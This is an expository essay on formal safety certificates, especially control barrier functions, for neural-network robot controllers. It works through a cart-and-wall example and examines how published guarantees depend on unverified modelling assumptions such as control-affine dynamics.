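# How formal safety certificates for learned controllers depend on unverified structural assumptions

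## What does a safety certificate for a learned controller prove?

A safety certificate is a function that lets an engineer prove that a controlled physical system, such as a drone, a car or a robot arm, will stay out of dangerous states. The theory is more than a century old, according to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), but learned controllers are newer. A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network fitted to data, that maps the system's measured state to a command. Neural networks can represent rules too complicated for anyone to write by hand, which makes them useful but also hard to check by reading them.

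Testing provides evidence of safety, but a system that succeeds in a million trials can still fail on the next one (Kim, 2026, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*). A certificate covers every state in a region, including states nobody tested. However, the proof is about a mathematical model. It applies to the physical system, which control engineers call the plant, only under assumptions about how well the model describes that system.

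### A cart and a wall

Put a cart on a straight track with a wall at one end. Two numbers describe the cart at any moment: its distance p from the wall and its velocity v, which is negative when the cart moves toward the wall. Together they make up the state, x = (p, v). The input u is the acceleration that the motor and brakes produce, up to a limit of u_max in either direction. The dynamics, meaning the rule for how the state changes, are

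dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, with |u| ≤ u_max.

The cart must not go through the wall, so the acceptable states are those with p ≥ 0. A proof of safety needs a set that is also forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it for all later time. The set p ≥ 0 is not forward invariant. Suppose the cart is 1 metre from the wall, moving toward it at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its position is acceptable, but it needs 10 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall. In Kim's more extreme example, a cart already touching the wall moves toward it at the speed of light c. Its position is p(t) = −ct + ½ut², which turns negative at once under any command u the cart can carry out.

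The stopping distance gives the right set. Under full braking, a cart approaching at speed |v| needs |v|/u_max seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is |v|/2, so it covers v²/(2u_max). If p is at least that large, the cart can stop in time. If p is smaller, it cannot. The largest set that some controller can keep the cart inside is therefore

- p ≥ 0, when the cart is standing still or moving away from the wall;
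- p ≥ v²/(2u_max), when it is moving toward the wall.

This is the cart's safe set for the purposes of a proof. With the numbers above, a cart approaching at 10 metres per second must be at least 10 metres away to be in it. The size of the set depends on u_max, a physical property of the brakes.

### The control barrier function

Two kinds of certificate dominate the literature. A Lyapunov function is a kind of generalised energy that is zero at one target state and positive elsewhere. It falls along every path of the system, which proves that the system settles at the target. A control barrier function (CBF) proves that the system stays inside a set, but not where it goes within that set.

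For the cart, a suitable function is the room left over after an emergency stop:

h(x) = p − v²/(2u_max) when v < 0, and h(x) = p otherwise.

It is nonnegative exactly on the safe set and zero on the boundary. The general definition, in the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give it, starts from dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f is the drift, which is what the system does when the input is zero, and g is the input matrix, which says how strongly and in which direction each input acts. For the cart, f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Engineers call such dynamics control-affine, because the input enters linearly. A continuously differentiable function h is a CBF if, at every state x in a region containing the safe set,

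sup over admissible u of [ ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The bracket is the rate of change of h, by the chain rule. Its first term comes from drift, and the controller can influence the second. "Sup" means the highest value that any admissible command can achieve, so the inequality requires only that some good enough command exists. The function α on the right limits how fast h may fall. It is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. This lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary. Earlier versions of the condition did not allow h to fall anywhere, which for the cart would mean never using up any of its spare room.

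For the cart, when v < 0, h changes at the rate v(1 − u/u_max). Full braking (u = u_max) raises this rate to zero, which is at least −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0. When v ≥ 0, the rate is v, which is nonnegative and so also meets the condition. Therefore h is a CBF on the safe set.

The inequality keeps the system inside because α(h) = 0 at the boundary, where h = 0, so a controller that obeys the inequality holds the rate of change of h at zero or above. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this boundary condition is necessary and sufficient for invariance. If α(h) = γh, for example, h can lose at most a fixed proportion of its value per unit of time, so it never falls below h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

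The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary. Otherwise one could choose h = p³, whose rate of change, 3p²v, is zero at the wall at any speed, so the boundary test would pass even if the cart drove through the wall. The controller must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its command changes at no more than some finite rate as the state changes. This ensures that the equations have exactly one solution from each starting point.

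The converse also holds. Ames and colleagues state that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set of this kind, then the h that describes the set is a CBF on it. So the method can in principle certify every such set, though finding h is a separate problem.

They also note that if the inequality holds in a region around the safe set as well, a system that noise or modelling error has pushed out will drift back in. The cart does not meet this condition. Once it is inside its stopping distance, no admissible command satisfies the inequality, and the cart cannot return to the safe set before it reaches the wall.

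### Candidate functions and safety filters

A function that is nonnegative only on acceptable states remains a candidate CBF until someone shows that the inequality holds everywhere it must under the real input limits. Kim insists on this distinction because designers often take their candidates straight from geometry, for example by using the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The plain distance h = p is not a valid CBF for the cart. Its rate of change is v, which does not contain u, so no command can alter that rate instantly. Designers get around this by differentiating again until the input appears, which gives a high-order CBF. The input limits still apply, so if speeds are unlimited, no certificate can prove that the cart stays in the set p ≥ 0 from every state in it.

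Kim's simulations illustrate the gap. A disc-shaped robot with the same kind of dynamics as the cart, but in two dimensions, and a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared had to cross a 10-by-10-metre area containing ten round obstacles. A controller that only checked whether the predicted position two time steps ahead was free of collision crashed in 87 to 93% of 100 trials, depending on the speed limit. High-order CBFs built from the obstacle geometry had no collisions when α was set cautiously, at the two lowest gains, but crashed in 50 to 82% of trials at the highest gain, even though the formula for h was the same. A steep α lets the robot approach an obstacle at speed and then requires more braking than the robot can produce. Kim cautions that 100 trials without a crash do not show that a setting is valid, although a crash does show that it is invalid.

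A valid CBF becomes useful in operation through a safety filter, a program that changes the controller's command as little as possible so that the inequality holds. If the learned controller proposes the command k(x), the filter solves

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over admissible u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The constraint is linear in u, so if the input limits are linear too, this is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints). Computers solve small quadratic programs very quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) reports that controllers of this type had already run on a walking robot and on scale cars, solving 200 to 1,000 of these programs per second.

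For the approaching cart, the constraint is u ≥ u_max(1 − α(h)/|v|). This example uses the earlier numbers, with α(h) = h and a learned controller that commands coasting, so k(x) = 0. At 20 metres or more from the wall, the filter does not change the command. At 12 metres, h is 2, and the filter replaces coasting with braking at 4 metres per second squared. At 10 metres, only full braking satisfies the constraint.

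With a filter in place, nobody has to understand the network that proposes k(x). Safety depends on h, the dynamics in the constraint, and the program having a solution. If no admissible command satisfies the constraint at some state, the filter has no output there and the theorem does not apply.

According to *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026), the filter's output is continuous if, at every state in the safe set, some command strictly inside the input limits satisfies the inequality with a margin. The cart fails this condition on its boundary curve, where only full braking satisfies the inequality, and only with exact equality. A designer can compute h assuming gentler braking than the cart can deliver. This shrinks the safe set but leaves a margin while the cart is moving toward the wall.

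### Training a certificate and checking it

The formula for the cart's h came from school physics. For a robot with a dozen state variables, there is usually no such formula, so researchers train a neural network to serve as h, often training it together with the controller.

The method turns the certificate's conditions into a training loss. The loss is the average amount by which the network violates the conditions across a large number of randomly drawn states, with satisfied conditions counting as zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this average. In one 2022 example, Dawson and colleagues trained a CBF to keep one satellite at a safe distance from another, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 100,000 sampled states.

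A loss of zero in this procedure shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but a proof must also cover every state in between. The procedure therefore needs a verifier, a program that either proves that the inequality holds throughout a region or looks for a state where it fails. Any such state, called a counterexample, is added to the training set and the network is retrained. This repeats until the verifier finds no counterexample.

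Dawson and colleagues credit *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) as the first work to train a controller and its certificate jointly in such a loop. Its verifier was an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution. The formula describes a state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions, so if it has no solution, the conditions hold. This solver works to a numerical tolerance, so some of its counterexamples may be spurious, but its "no solution" results are reliable.

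*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, also from 2020, describes how a network tends to overfit counterexamples when it receives them one or two at a time during training, which produces a long run of counterexamples lying close together. To address this, the method adds extra points with each counterexample.

*Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) says that verifying a neural CBF means proving that the filter has a solution at every state and that the region where h is nonnegative lies inside the region of acceptable states. The paper still describes efficient verification as an open problem, because the check involves the network's derivative as well as the network itself. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues cited one exact method, which had been demonstrated only on networks of up to 16 neurons.

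Verification has become much faster since then. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the expression over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

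*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a separate verifier by computing the loss over whole sets of states. Its bounds can only overestimate a violation, so a loss of zero proves that there is none.

Many systems described as safe skip verification and use the barrier inequality only as a penalty during training. Kim calls these "safety-informed". In the crowd-navigation part of the same study, two robot policies learned by trial and error to cross a space with up to 20 moving obstacles, and one received an extra reward for respecting a barrier condition. With 20 obstacles, the extra reward cut the collision rate over 500 test runs from 19.4% to 15.6%. Adding a filter at run time cut it to 10.8% for the plain policy and 9.8% for the other. These are real improvements,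 but even the filtered policies are far from guaranteed to avoid collisions. Kim explains that limited actuation can make it impossible to satisfy several constraints at once, and that the controller acts every tenth of a second, while the theorem assumes it acts continuously.

### From the model to the plant

In the tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues, the user gives the verifier code for the controller, the certificate and a dynamics model f. The verifier combines them into one expression and bounds it. "Verified" means that the certificate's inequality holds for this network, with this f, on this box of states. The verifier treats f the same way whether it is textbook mechanics or another neural network fitted to recorded motion. If f has the cart braking at 5 metres per second squared and the real brakes manage only 3, the verifier still returns "verified".

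More computation cannot close this gap, because the verifier's inputs do not include the plant itself. A proof can be valid even when the model is wrong. Dawson and colleagues list the usual discrepancies between model and hardware: state estimation errors, delays, outside disturbances, unmodeled effects, and actuator limits.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this division a formal shape. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, together with whatever its designers used offline, such as training data. An operational guarantee is a statement about the deployed system in its actual surroundings, and events can refute it: the cart hits the wall or it does not. An assumption is a statement that ties the two together, and it too must be capable of being false. The relation between them is a conditional:

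abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

For the cart, the abstract guarantee is that the modelled cart never reaches p < 0 under the filter. The assumptions are that the real cart obeys dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and that its brakes deliver u_max. If the guarantee and the assumptions both hold, the real cart does not hit the wall.

When an assumption is false, the plant may still be safe (a cart with better brakes than the model's is safer), but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so. Li and colleagues define an assumption as a condition necessary for the guarantee, which seems slightly too strong, because the assumption is necessary only for the proof.

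Published guarantees rest on a great many such statements, 423 of them in the 104 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, and Kim charges that some come close to assuming the safety they set out to prove. For certificates of the kind described here, four structural assumptions do most of the work:

- Control-affine form: the plant's dynamics really are f(x) + g(x)u, so that the inequality is linear in the command and the filter is a quadratic program.
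- Known actuation: the input matrix and the input limits in the proof match what the motors and brakes deliver.
- Lipschitz bounds: the relevant functions change no faster than a known rate, which is how Tayal, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment*, extend a check at finitely many states to all the states between them.
- Disturbance bounds: unmodelled pushes on the plant stay below a stated size, since a CBF tolerates only limited perturbation of the dynamics, a question that Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse.

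## Which assumptions do published guarantees rest on?

Published guarantees rest on more than the four structural assumptions above. Li and colleagues looked for others in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world. Of these, 43 concern verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance, meaning methods that monitor and correct a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, about four assumptions and three guarantees per paper.

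The team built its categories from the papers themselves instead of fixing them in advance, a method that social scientists call grounded theory. The coders looked for passages that state a guarantee or a condition for one, using cues such as "assume", "given" and "provided that". For each assumption they recorded a paraphrase, an attempt at a formal version, the guarantee it supports, and any stated consequences of its failure. They left out statements that no observation could refute, such as that the environment behaves reasonably. They then sorted the assumptions under 14 tags in four categories, and coded a sample of 10 to 20% twice to check for consistency.

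### What the survey found

One assumption could receive several tags, and the coders assigned 637 in all. The shares were:

- Modelling, 53.8%: system abstraction (35.5%), model validity (14.3%), and properties of neural networks (the remaining 4%).
- External constraints, 19.0%: mainly fixed tools such as simulators and cost maps (10.0%), and the environment and other agents (7.1%).
- Physical, 18.7%: the range of starting or operating states (6.0%), plus actuation, timing and physical dynamics.
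- Interface and estimation, 8.5%: sensors, and the learned perception that interprets their output.

Actuation, sensing and neural regularity (bounds on a network's behaviour, such as a Lipschitz constant) each account for less than 6%. These percentages are shares of tags, not of assumptions. If no assumption received the same tag twice, system abstraction applies to about 226 of the 423 assumptions, or just over half.

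"System abstraction" covers properties of the mathematical model, and "model validity" covers the match between that model and the plant. For the cart, the assumption that the model has the form f(x) + g(x)u is an abstraction, which anyone can confirm by reading the equations. Whether the real cart follows those equations at 10 metres per second is a matter of validity, and confirming it requires testing a cart. Abstraction tags outnumber validity tags by about five to two.

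Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety than of those behind feasibility or performance, although Li and colleagues had expected safety guarantees to come with perception assumptions, since a missed obstacle can cause a crash. Sensing assumptions were also scarce, even where the guarantee depends directly on measurements. The team cites a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as a good exception. Its safety proof holds if at most k measurements are missing in any window of m, a limit that an engineer can compare with a sensor's log.

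Assumptions about neural networks were rarer still. Those that authors stated were usually about training, for example that the network has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Most authors treated the network as one more smooth function in the model. When such a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure. The team also found that many safety guarantees hold only from a declared set of starting states, so two methods called "robust" may cover quite different conditions.

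The survey ends with four recommendations:

- Say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, report the shape and size of the starting set, and how the result changes with its size.
- State the conditions on sensors and perception, such as limits on noise, delay and dropped measurements, and the lowest acceptable detection rate for objects that matter to safety.
- Report basic figures for each network, such as Lipschitz bounds, calibration errors and the limits of its operating range. The team points out that this needs no new analytic tools.
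- Separate the randomness in the training data from the randomness in operation, and give a risk level for each.

The last recommendation can be written as Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data collection and Ω is the operation of the system. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, if engineers collected data and built the controller many times, at least 95% of the resulting controllers would be safe on at least 99% of runs. With a single figure such as "99% safe", readers can't tell whether the probability covers randomness in the data collection or in the operation.

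### What a count of stated assumptions leaves out

The survey measures what authors write down. A low figure for sensing could mean that few guarantees depend on sensors, or that authors assume perfect sensors without saying so. Li and colleagues think unstated assumptions explain much of the low figure. That seems right to me as a description of robotics, but the count doesn't establish it. The coders looked for implicit assumptions too, but they could record only those they could support with a quotation. The method also makes careful authors look more dependent on assumptions than careless ones, because a paper that lists ten conditions adds ten entries, while a paper that needs the same ten but lists two adds only two.

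The count also does not measure how many of the 423 assumptions are false, because the coders recorded what authors wrote about violations but not whether anyone had tested for them. A kind of assumption that is rare in the literature can still be important, since a proof that needs five assumptions stops applying when any one of them fails.

The team names further limitations. Manual coding is subjective, and some statements coded as "system abstraction" may belong under sensing or neural networks, which would exaggerate the gaps the survey reports. The search terms, and the requirement that a paper contain an explicit guarantee, probably favoured work on modelling and verification. The survey also left out security, real-time scheduling and interaction with people. Authors may omit an assumption because of a page limit, so gaps in the papers may not exist in deployed systems.

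### Kim's charge of circularity

One assumption can contain the whole conclusion. Kim illustrates this with a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps the system inside a set C from every starting point in C, then C is forward invariant under that controller. The proof is immediate because the theorem assumes the definition of forward invariance.

Kim argues that many papers on CBFs have the same structure in a less obvious form. The standard theorem assumes a valid CBF, and showing that h is valid is the difficult part. A paper that invokes the theorem with only a candidate CBF has assumed that a safe controller exists and concluded that the system is safe.

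The converse result from Ames and colleagues shows that, for the sets it covers, assuming a valid CBF is just as strong as assuming that safety is achievable, so using the forward theorem to argue that the system can be kept safe is circular. The forward theorem is still useful in practice because a valid h lets a safety filter compute a safe command at each moment, while knowing only that a safe controller exists gives no way to find one.

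Kim reduces the flawed version to four steps:

1. Prove results for the general model dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.
2. Propose a candidate from geometry, h(x) = ‖x − x_obs‖² − R², which is positive outside a circle of radius R around an obstacle.
3. Build a safety filter from this h.
4. Conclude that the system is safe.

The experiments then use a single integrator, a robot model in which the command sets the velocity directly, so that dx/dt = u. The model has no drift, so u = 0 stops the robot at once and h stays constant. Since 0 ≥ −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0, the candidate from step 2 is a valid CBF for this robot under any input limits that allow u = 0. For a robot with inertia, the candidate is generally not valid, for the same reason that plain distance failed for the cart.

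The theory covers robots that need time to brake, but the experiment uses one that can stop instantly. In Kim's simulations, robots of this simpler kind avoided every collision even with a crude check on their next position. Designers often make a similar simplification for robot arms. They treat joint velocity as the command because a fast inner controller tracks it, but the arm has mass and cannot change velocity instantly. Moving obstacles make the problem harder even without inertia, because they can hit a robot that is standing still, so the proof needs an assumption about how fast they move.

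Kim does not count how many papers argue this way, so it is unclear how common the full four-step pattern is. The remedy is a short checklist for authors:

- State the safe set, the range of states the claim covers, and whether the claim is about continuous time or about a controller that acts at intervals.
- Call a function a candidate until someone has verified it, and do not apply the theorem to it before then.
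- Show, by argument or computation, that an admissible command exists at every relevant state under the input limits.

This would catch the four-step argument. It would not catch a wrong model.

### When is a conditional theorem enough?

Every theorem has conditions. Kim accepts that the CBF theorem is correct and objects only when authors treat its conditions as met without checking. Conditional theorems are useful because they let a mathematician prove that safety follows from certain facts and an engineer later check whether those facts hold for a particular machine.

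I find this reply convincing when the assumption is easier to check than safety itself, as it is for the cart. A few lines of algebra show that the cart's h is valid for a given u_max. The remaining assumption is about the brakes, and a technician can check it on a test track.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) searches for a valid barrier function using recorded one-step motions of the system, rather than assuming that one exists. It enforces the barrier condition at the sampled states, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. The search can fail or return an empty safe set, so the conclusion is not built into the assumption. The one remaining assumption is the Lipschitz constant that determines the size of the margin, which the paper takes as known and which someone still has to justify.

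The reply is much weaker when the condition is as hard to establish as the conclusion, or when nobody later checks it. It also fails when authors assume only that some constant exists and give no way to find its value, because an engineer then has no number to compare with a measurement.

### The reasons authors give

Three other papers show how authors defend such conditions. The system in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) collects data about its unknown dynamics whenever its safety filter has no solution. The method in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) updates a learned model when the model becomes too uncertain about the effect of the input. The method in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues,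 2026) overrides a learned robot motion when it would leave a precomputed set of safe states. The table gives one assumption from each of these papers and one from the work on recorded motions.

| Paper | Assumption | Authors' reason | Tested on a plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capone and colleagues | Some command always satisfies the barrier inequality with a fixed margin to spare | "Not very conservative", given that a CBF exists | No, simulations only |
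| Strong and colleagues | A Lipschitz constant of the system is known | "Reasonable", because many methods estimate it from data | No, numerical examples in two dimensions |
| Lederer and colleagues | The input's effect never falls below a positive minimum | Holds for many mechanical systems, where it relates to inertia | No, simulations only |
| Kumar and colleagues | The acceleration the robot achieves stays within a bound w of the one intended | One of several "mild assumptions" | Robot-arm runs, but no reported measurement of w |

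Simulations cannot test whether a real plant satisfies these assumptions. Whoever builds the simulation chooses its equations, and those equations determine whether the assumptions hold in the simulated system.

Capone and colleagues assume a margin that is a stronger requirement than the phrase "not very conservative" suggests. The cart's h is a valid CBF but fails this condition, because even full braking leaves no margin on the boundary curve. No choice of α changes this, since α(0) = 0. They acknowledge later in the paper that the assumption can seem strict, and suggest requiring it only in the part of the safe set that the system visits. This is a sensible way to weaken the assumption, but it would require showing that the system stays in that part.

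In the paper by Lederer and colleagues, six of the seven numbered assumptions come with such a reassurance, for example "generally not restrictive" or "does not pose a significant limitation". One of these six is that the unknown parts of the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. Lederer and colleagues correctly note that a wide range of systems meet this condition, but that does not give the Lipschitz constants for a particular system. Their formula for the model's error contains those constants, so a user who wants the stated probability of safety needs valid upper bounds on them.

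"Not restrictive" usually means that a class of systems is large, but a certificate is valid only if the particular plant belongs to that class, with the particular numbers that appear in the proof. Capone and colleagues also use the phrase for the assumption that the original controller, before filtering, is Lipschitz continuous, and note that most types of neural network qualify. The phrase is fair in this case because the assumption can be checked from the network's code and weights, which the designer has, whereas a plant's dynamics can't be inspected in the same way.

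Kumar and colleagues are more explicit than most and list five conditions for their guarantee. Two concern the soundness of the computation. The other three are that the achieved acceleration stays within the bound, that the map of the workspace and obstacles matches reality, and that the safety margin covers the robot's hand and tool. A user could check these conditions in a laboratory. Kumar and colleagues go too far, though, when they write that their hardware experiments demonstrate that the guarantees hold in the real world. A few successful runs are compatible with the guarantee but do not establish the bound w. The one hardware run with an obstacle used a virtual one, so it did not test whether the system could locate a real obstacle.

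Their simulations also show that an unstated condition can matter. In 300 trials, the method had no collisions and completed 95.67% of the tasks, and most of the failures were timeouts or violations of joint limits. The authors explain that their model describes the motion of the robot's hand but leaves out joint dynamics. None of the five conditions mentions joint limits, so checking all five would not have revealed this problem.

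Authors can also choose not to claim a guarantee. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) assume control-affine dynamics without giving a reason, but they say that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety. Readers can judge the safety filter by its results. In a simple navigation task with a single-integrator robot, it prevented every collision in 500 runs with each of three controllers. When the robot had to navigate from images, the average collision rate was 1.3%, even though stopping would always have been safe.

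## What does the control-affine form provide, and what happens when the plant lacks it?

Tabbara and Sibai's assumption of control-affine dynamics is common. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that adaptive control, a much older field, typically makes it too. The CBF theorem does not need this form. Ames, Notomista and colleagues (2020), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws*, state it for a general model dx/dt = F(x, u), where the command can enter in any smooth way. The affine form matters for computation because it lets a filter find a safe command in milliseconds and lets a verifier replace a search over all commands with a few evaluations.

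### A linear constraint for the filter

At any given moment the filter knows the state x, so f(x), g(x), h(x) and ∇h(x) are just numbers. Write a for ∇h·f + α(h) and b for ∇h·g. The CBF inequality becomes

a + b·u ≥ 0.

With two inputs, the commands u that satisfy a + b·u ≥ 0 lie on one side of a straight line. Linear input limits cut off more of the plane but leave a convex set, so the line segment between any two safe commands contains only safe commands. A closed convex set has exactly one point closest to the learned controller's proposal k, so a solver can't get stuck at a wrong answer. Without input limits, the filter has a formula. It returns k − (a + b·k)b/‖b‖² if a + b·k is negative, and k otherwise.

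Without the affine form, the set of safe commands can split into separate intervals. Suppose a plant has dx/dt = u − 0.5u² and a wall at x = 1, so that h = 1 − x. At the wall, the safe commands are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 2. If the learned controller's proposal changes from 0.9 to 1.1, the nearest safe command changes from 0 to 2. The filter's output therefore jumps, but the theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller.

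With several inputs, finding the nearest safe command requires solving a non-convex program, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that a worst-case solving time is difficult to guarantee for such programs. This is a problem in a moving car, where a filter that misses its deadline is useless.

Affine dynamics don't guarantee a convex program either if the model predicts the next state instead of a rate of change, as many learned models do. The condition then constrains h(f(x) + g(x)u), which may be nonlinear in u because h may be nonlinear. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) warn in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* that the program can be non-convex even with linear dynamics. For example, if a robot's next position must lie outside a round obstacle,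 the set of allowed positions has a hole in it and so isn't convex.

### Corners for the verifier

A verifier needs the best admissible command at each state. Suppose each input uᵢ can range from −uᵢ,max to uᵢ,max. Because a + b·u is linear, the best command pushes every input to whichever limit matches the sign of bᵢ. The highest achievable value is

a + |b₁|u₁,max + |b₂|u₂,max + …

The verifier no longer has to search over commands and only has to bound this one expression over the states. For any other flat-sided set of inputs (a polytope), the best command is also at a corner. In the simple case of the cart, checking full braking was enough.

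*VertexCBF* (2026) uses the same fact when training neural CBFs, searching only the corners for commands. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also assumes affine dynamics and a polytope of inputs, on the grounds that these assumptions match its quadratic-program filter. This is a reason of convenience, not evidence that the robot satisfies them. The paper also assumes that the dynamics model is known and stays the same from data generation to deployment.

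If the plant is not control-affine, the best command may lie inside the box of allowed commands rather than at a corner. With dx/dt = u − 0.5u², a wall at x = 0 and commands between −3 and 3, the corners produce rates of −7.5 and −1.5, while u = 1 produces +0.5. Checking only the corners of the true dynamics would therefore reject a valid CBF, which is wasteful but not dangerous, whereas checking the corners of an incorrect affine model is dangerous.

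Checking only the corners also works when the engineer knows the equations but not every parameter value. Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, write the unknown parts of f and g as known functions multiplied by unknown parameters, each between known limits. For a fixed command, the rate of change of h is linear in those parameters, so its worst value occurs where every parameter is at one of its limits. Constraining u at each of these finitely many combinations therefore covers all the models in between. Each constraint is linear in u, so the filter remains a quadratic program.

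With n parameters there are 2ⁿ extreme models, one at each corner, so twenty parameters would mean more than a million constraints. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by adding variables to the program that pick out the worst corner, so it needs only the 2n parameter limits, or 40 for twenty parameters. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (2020) also obtains a quadratic program, by enclosing a learned model's error in a polytope.

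Cohen and colleagues argue that working with parameters is practical for robots, because engineers usually know the structure of the equations and are unsure only about quantities such as inertia and friction. This is a good argument for a robot arm. But if the assumed structure is wrong, the plant may not lie between the extreme models.

### Which plants have the form?

Rigid bodies driven by forces and torques have it, because acceleration is proportional to force. For a robot arm with joint angles q, the equations of motion are

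M(q) d²q/dt² = τ − (terms for gravity, friction and rotation),

where M is the inertia matrix and τ is the vector of motor torques. Dividing through by M leaves τ multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the state. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, list arms, cart-poles (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and quadrotors as robots commonly modelled this way.

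Whether a model is control-affine can depend on which quantity counts as the input. A rotor's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a quadrotor model is affine in thrust but not in rotor speed. This is easy to fix because each thrust corresponds to one speed, so software can convert between them.

Squires and colleagues use an aircraft model whose inputs are thrust, bank angle μ and load factor n, which is lift relative to weight. Drag contains n² and the rate of turn contains n sin μ, so the model is not affine in these inputs even in ordinary flight. Stall makes the problem worse. When the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow can detach from the wing and the control surfaces, and lift suddenly drops (*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems*, 2024). *Modeling for Control of Symmetric Aerial Vehicles Subjected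 to Aerodynamic Forces* (2012) found that pronounced stall also rules out a change of variables that otherwise simplifies the aerodynamic forces for control.

A model with a nonlinear lift curve can still be control-affine if the wing's angle to the air is part of the state, because the curve then belongs in f(x), which may be nonlinear. The form fails if that angle is the command, or if a control surface stalls and its force stops rising with its deflection.

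In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state their theory for an affine aircraft model, then test a filter on a modified F-16. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on g-forces, altitude and location, and the filter enforced all of them. The filter predicted where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and blended the pilot's command with that manoeuvre near the edge of the safe set. The flights are strong evidence that the filter works on a real aircraft in those conditions, but weaker evidence for the linear constraint, because the filter did not solve a quadratic program.

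*Guaranteed Cost Model Predictive Control-based Driver Assistance System for Vehicle Stabilization* (2016) says that drivers lose control when one or more tyres saturate and can't supply any more force. Past that point, extra steering no longer adds the sideways force that an affine model predicts. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) accounts for saturation in its braking controller by choosing a backup set so that the braking forces do not saturate at the equilibrium. The controller's predictions assume that the driver holds the steering wheel still.

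Brunke and colleagues write the learned part of a robot's dynamics as a general function of state x, command u and noise. A neural network that takes x and u together as input will usually be nonlinear in both. A designer can make the model control-affine by having one network output f(x) and another output g(x), but this doesn't change the robot's actual dynamics.

### When a stronger correction makes matters worse

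Suppose the model is dx/dt = u, the plant is dx/dt = u − 0.5u², and the safe set is x ≥ 0, so that h = x. In the model, positive commands push the system away from danger.

| Command u | Rate in the model | Rate in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

The model and the plant agree closely for small commands, so data from gentle operation would make the model look right. The plant's push peaks at u = 1 and then falls, much as a wing's lift does beyond stall.

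The filter uses the model, so it requires u ≥ −α(x). If the learned controller proposes u = 3 to get away from the boundary quickly, the filter allows the command, and the plant moves toward danger at a speed of 1.5.

Adding a safety margin can make this worse. Suppose the learned controller proposes 0, and an engineer adds a margin to the constraint so that the filter requires u ≥ m at the boundary. With m = 1, the system moves away from danger at a rate of 0.5. With m = 2 it does not move, and with m = 3 the filter drives the plant out of the safe set.

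Recovery fails in the same way. With α(h) = 10h, the model predicts that the filter will bring the system back from outside the safe set. At x = −0.1 the filter commands at least 1, and a command of 1 brings the system back. At x = −0.3 it commands at least 3, which pushes the system further out. The filter then responds with a still larger command.

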